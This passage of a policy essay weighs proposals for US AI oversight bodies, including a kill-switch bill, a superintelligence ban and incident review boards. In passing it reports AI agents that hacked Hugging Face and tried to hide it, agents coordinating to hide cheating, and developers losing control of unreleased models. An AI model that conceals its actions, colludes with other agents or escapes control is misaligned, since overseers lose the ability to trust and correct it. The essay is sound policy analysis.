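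The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. As Higgs would have predicted, legislators responded to the breach with a proposal they already had. But the breach also showed that an internal test can be the source of the danger, which the drafters evidently did not expect. People who favour waiting can take some comfort from that lesson, though it will help only if Congress changes the text.

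Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass, he should be able to reintroduce it in the next Congress, because he will join the Democratic leadership then.

Part of the wider dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people more. Before any agency exists, the two sides are already bargaining in the way Moe described, with each giving up parts of a design to get the rest.

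The government has already used existing powers to stop a model. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Existing powers can therefore work quickly, but they are crude, and officials may not know what effect they will have.

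### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much larger plan on September 23. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level department with a board of expert advisers. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the bans could get up to 20 years in prison.

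The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would presumably cover the agents that hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide it, and it might also cover many ordinary chatbots, depending on how the department defined deception.

The plan avoids some earlier mistakes. The department would have one broad purpose and stronger legal powers than any body in the ten cases, and Congress would create it by statute. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, gives no staff numbers or opening date. The department would be more like the TSA than NASA because it would have to find almost all its experts.

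The proposal's most original feature is a pause on advanced development until the department is "up and running" and has clear rules. Regulated companies normally gain from a slow or underfunded regulator. Under a pause, they would lose money every month that the department was not ready, so they would have reason to help staff it. They would also press officials to declare it ready too soon. The TSA hired its screeners on time, but auditors found that it still lacked recurrent training for them. Congress would therefore need a stricter test of readiness than an opening date. For example, it could require the department to find dangerous abilities that outside experts had hidden in a test model.

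Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will set the House's agenda from January, but Trump could veto the bill, and even some safety advocates have doubts. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

It is also unclear whether the breach is the main reason for what political will there is. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation and his warning about human extinction, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress created the TSA within ten weeks of September 11, but five months after the July breach it had not created any AI agency. A warning that kills nobody may be too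 weak to make Congress create one.

### Review boards

Investigating incidents is cheaper than licensing models. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill from November would create a joint review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*) links the bill to a series of technology outages and says the legislators also propose safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

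A joint board could share investigators and would always have work. But outages are common and escapes by AI agents have been rare so far, so the board might end up spending nearly all its time on outages. Hancock feared a similar drift of attention in public health.

The November proposal has a close precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in May 2021 after Russian hackers had entered government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and private security experts who served part-time, and it had no power to compel evidence. The security executive Tarah Wheeler told a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024 that the board "should be a critical line in our defenses".

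The board completed three reviews. The toughest, in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft, which had cooperated with the review, promised to put security first. A board with almost no formal power can therefore embarrass a very large company. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, which Biden's order had made its first task.

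In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees. This ended the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Biden had created the board by executive order, so the administration did not need Congress to end it. Lewis found that agencies created by statute face about half the risk of termination that others do, which suggests that a board created by law would be safer, though a president could still leave its seats empty.

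An institution's membership also affects how well it works. A July draft from the U.S. Senate (2026), on Senator Mark Warner's website, describes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board made up of outside experts and officials from several government bodies, including CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury. These members would bring useful knowledge, but officials on loan tend to defend their own agencies, as the members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council did. An investigation that might criticise CISA should probably not depend on people CISA has chosen.

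### Two institutes built without a disaster

Britain and the United States have already built small expert bodies on AI without a disaster to prompt them. The British government announced a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It competed for researchers by offering salaries that were unusually high for the civil service. In May 2024 it published its first test results and released its testing software for anyone to use. The taskforce therefore took about 13 months to go from announcement to useful work.

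The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, after an executive order in October 2023. Congress allotted it only about $10 million for its first full year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release, and late that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it more work on national security and competitiveness.

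These cases suggest that governments can build institutions before something goes wrong, but they are much less encouraging about how much power those institutions will have. Both institutes need companies' agreement to see unreleased models, and neither can block a release. The British institute reportedly had trouble getting early access from several companies in its first months. A company that expects an embarrassing result can delay access or limit what testers see, which an airline or an oil company cannot lawfully do to its inspectors.

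Good tests do not make a release safe by themselves, either. The July breach happened while OpenAI was running its own test, so a government body that tests dangerous abilities will also need very secure facilities to keep its tests from causing another incident.

The institutes are the obvious candidates to provide the kind of competence that NASA inherited from NACA. But NACA had about 8,000 employees, and each of these bodies has at most a few hundred. If a government expanded one of them tenfold in a year, nine out of ten staff would be new. That is still better than starting from nothing, provided the government keeps the experienced staff and doesn't overload them with other duties. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the American centre work with CISA on the security of open-source software. This work is useful, but if a small body takes on too much of it, its testing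 of frontier models will suffer.

### How much AI changes in 18 months

Congress took about 14 months after September 11 to pass the Homeland Security Act, and most of the agencies moved after about 18. AI can change a great deal in that time. One measure comes from *TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, which tested how efficiently models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from the same computing power as the best of the human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a measure keeps doubling at that rate, then:

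*growth = 2^(months ÷ 3)*

| Milestone | Months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's deadline for rules under the Kill Switch Act | 3 | 2-fold |
| British taskforce, from announcement to institute | 7 | 5-fold |
| Homeland Security Act | 14 | 25-fold |
| Transfer of most agencies to the department | 18 | 64-fold |
| GAO's minimum for transforming a large organisation | 60 | About 1 million-fold |

The calculation illustrates pace and does not measure risk. A model that needs a sixty-fourth of the computing power to get a research result is not 64 times as likely to cause a disaster, because the danger also depends on what the model can reach, how well its developer controls it and who is using it. TasteVal also had a fixed coding agent run the experiments, so it leaves out much of what a research team does. The trend covers less than a year, and the million-fold figure in the last row mostly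 shows that extending it for five years is unreasonable.

The table shows why a new agency should avoid fixed technical definitions. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every eight months, a $100 million model would cost $25 million after 16 months, and a newcomer could train an equally capable model that the Act wouldn't cover. The bill sensibly requires CISA to update the definitions every year, though a year may be too long.

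### Where the older cases mislead

A shortage of staff hurt the TSA most, and AI could ease that problem for a new safety agency. The agency would need hundreds of specialists, compared with the TSA's 55,000 screeners, and models could help those specialists read incident reports, write tests and search records. The agency could probably also avoid some of the administrative problems that took Homeland Security a decade to fix.

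But the best models belong to the companies the agency would supervise. When Anthropic suspended its models in June, an agency that relied on them would presumably have lost its tools. An agency should also hesitate to let a company's model judge that company's products, particularly after AI agents have coordinated to hide cheating. It could use models from several developers and have people check a sample of the results. Those people would have to understand the subject well enough to notice a bad answer, and most who do work for AI companies at salaries that governments can't match. The drilling regulator had the same difficulty with petroleum engineers.

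Another difference is that none of the earlier agencies needed a foreign rival's cooperation to do its main job at home. The TSA, for example, can screen every passenger boarding at an American airport. An American AI department could not inspect a Chinese laboratory, and opponents of strict rules argue that a slowdown in the United States would only help China. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for a deal with China on basic inspections.

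The biggest difference is that all ten agencies followed events that their governments survived. The nuclear industry, for example, could learn from Three Mile Island. If the first serious AI disaster is irreversible, there will be no chance to build an agency afterwards.

How much this matters depends on how often warnings come first. Suppose that a catastrophe has a constant 1 percent chance of happening each year until a competent agency exists, and that the agency then prevents it. Building now takes five years. Waiting means taking five years from the first warning. Preparing cuts this to two years, because the laws and core staff are ready. If warnings come *w* times a year, catastrophes *c* times, and the agency takes *T* years after a warning, then with either waiting or preparing:

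*chance of catastrophe before the agency works = c/(w + c) + w/(w + c) × (1 − e^(−cT))*

| Policy | A warning every year on average | A warning every ten years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5% | 5% |
| Wait | 6% | 14% |
| Prepare | 3% | 11% |

All the inputs are invented, and real risks would hardly stay constant while AI improves this fast, but the results show how the best choice depends on the frequency of warnings. When warnings are frequent, waiting does little harm and preparing does best, while building now is clearly better if they are rare. Only warnings that governments act on count, though. If there is one every year but Congress acts on only one in five, the figure for preparing rises to about 7 percent, and building now is again the better choice.

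The events of 2026 fit that last case well, because warnings have been frequent but Congress hasn't acted on them so far. People who want to prepare therefore need something that doesn't depend on a vote in a crisis, such as an institute with a secure budget, or a law passed now whose emergency powers take effect only after a defined incident. The Kill Switch Act partly takes the second approach, because the secretary can issue orders only after finding that an incident has occurred.

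### Could AI companies police one another?

American auditors policed themselves until 2002, and nuclear utilities still do in part, so Casar goes too far in saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". AI companies meet some of the conditions that made the nuclear inspectorate, INPO, effective. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their chief executives could meet in one room. These companies employ most of the experts and could afford a first-rate inspectorate. Several of their leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have called for more government oversight.

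AI companies share less of the fear that united nuclear utilities, which believed that one more accident at any of them could close every reactor. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, its rivals could keep selling theirs and may have gained customers. The July breach did not shut down the industry either. An AI company can therefore hope to profit from a competitor's accident, although a much worse accident might change that.

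AI companies also compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies. Inspectors on loan from a rival would see the methods a developer most wants to keep secret. Employing permanent inspectors who can't join a rival for a year or two after leaving could reduce this problem, but they would lack the up-to-date experience that borrowed inspectors bring.

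Enforcement is the largest gap. The leading companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it does not send teams to inspect and grade its members, and no insurer charges a company more after a bad grade. The groups behind the September letter complain that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Even INPO could not get Peach Bottom's managers removed until the federal regulator shut down the plant.

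An AI inspectorate would be in a weaker position today, because no American regulator has a clear general power to order a dangerous model shut down. If Congress passed something like the Kill Switch Act and paid for the staff to enforce it, private inspections might become worth trying. Companies would then have a reason to find problems in one another's systems before the government did.
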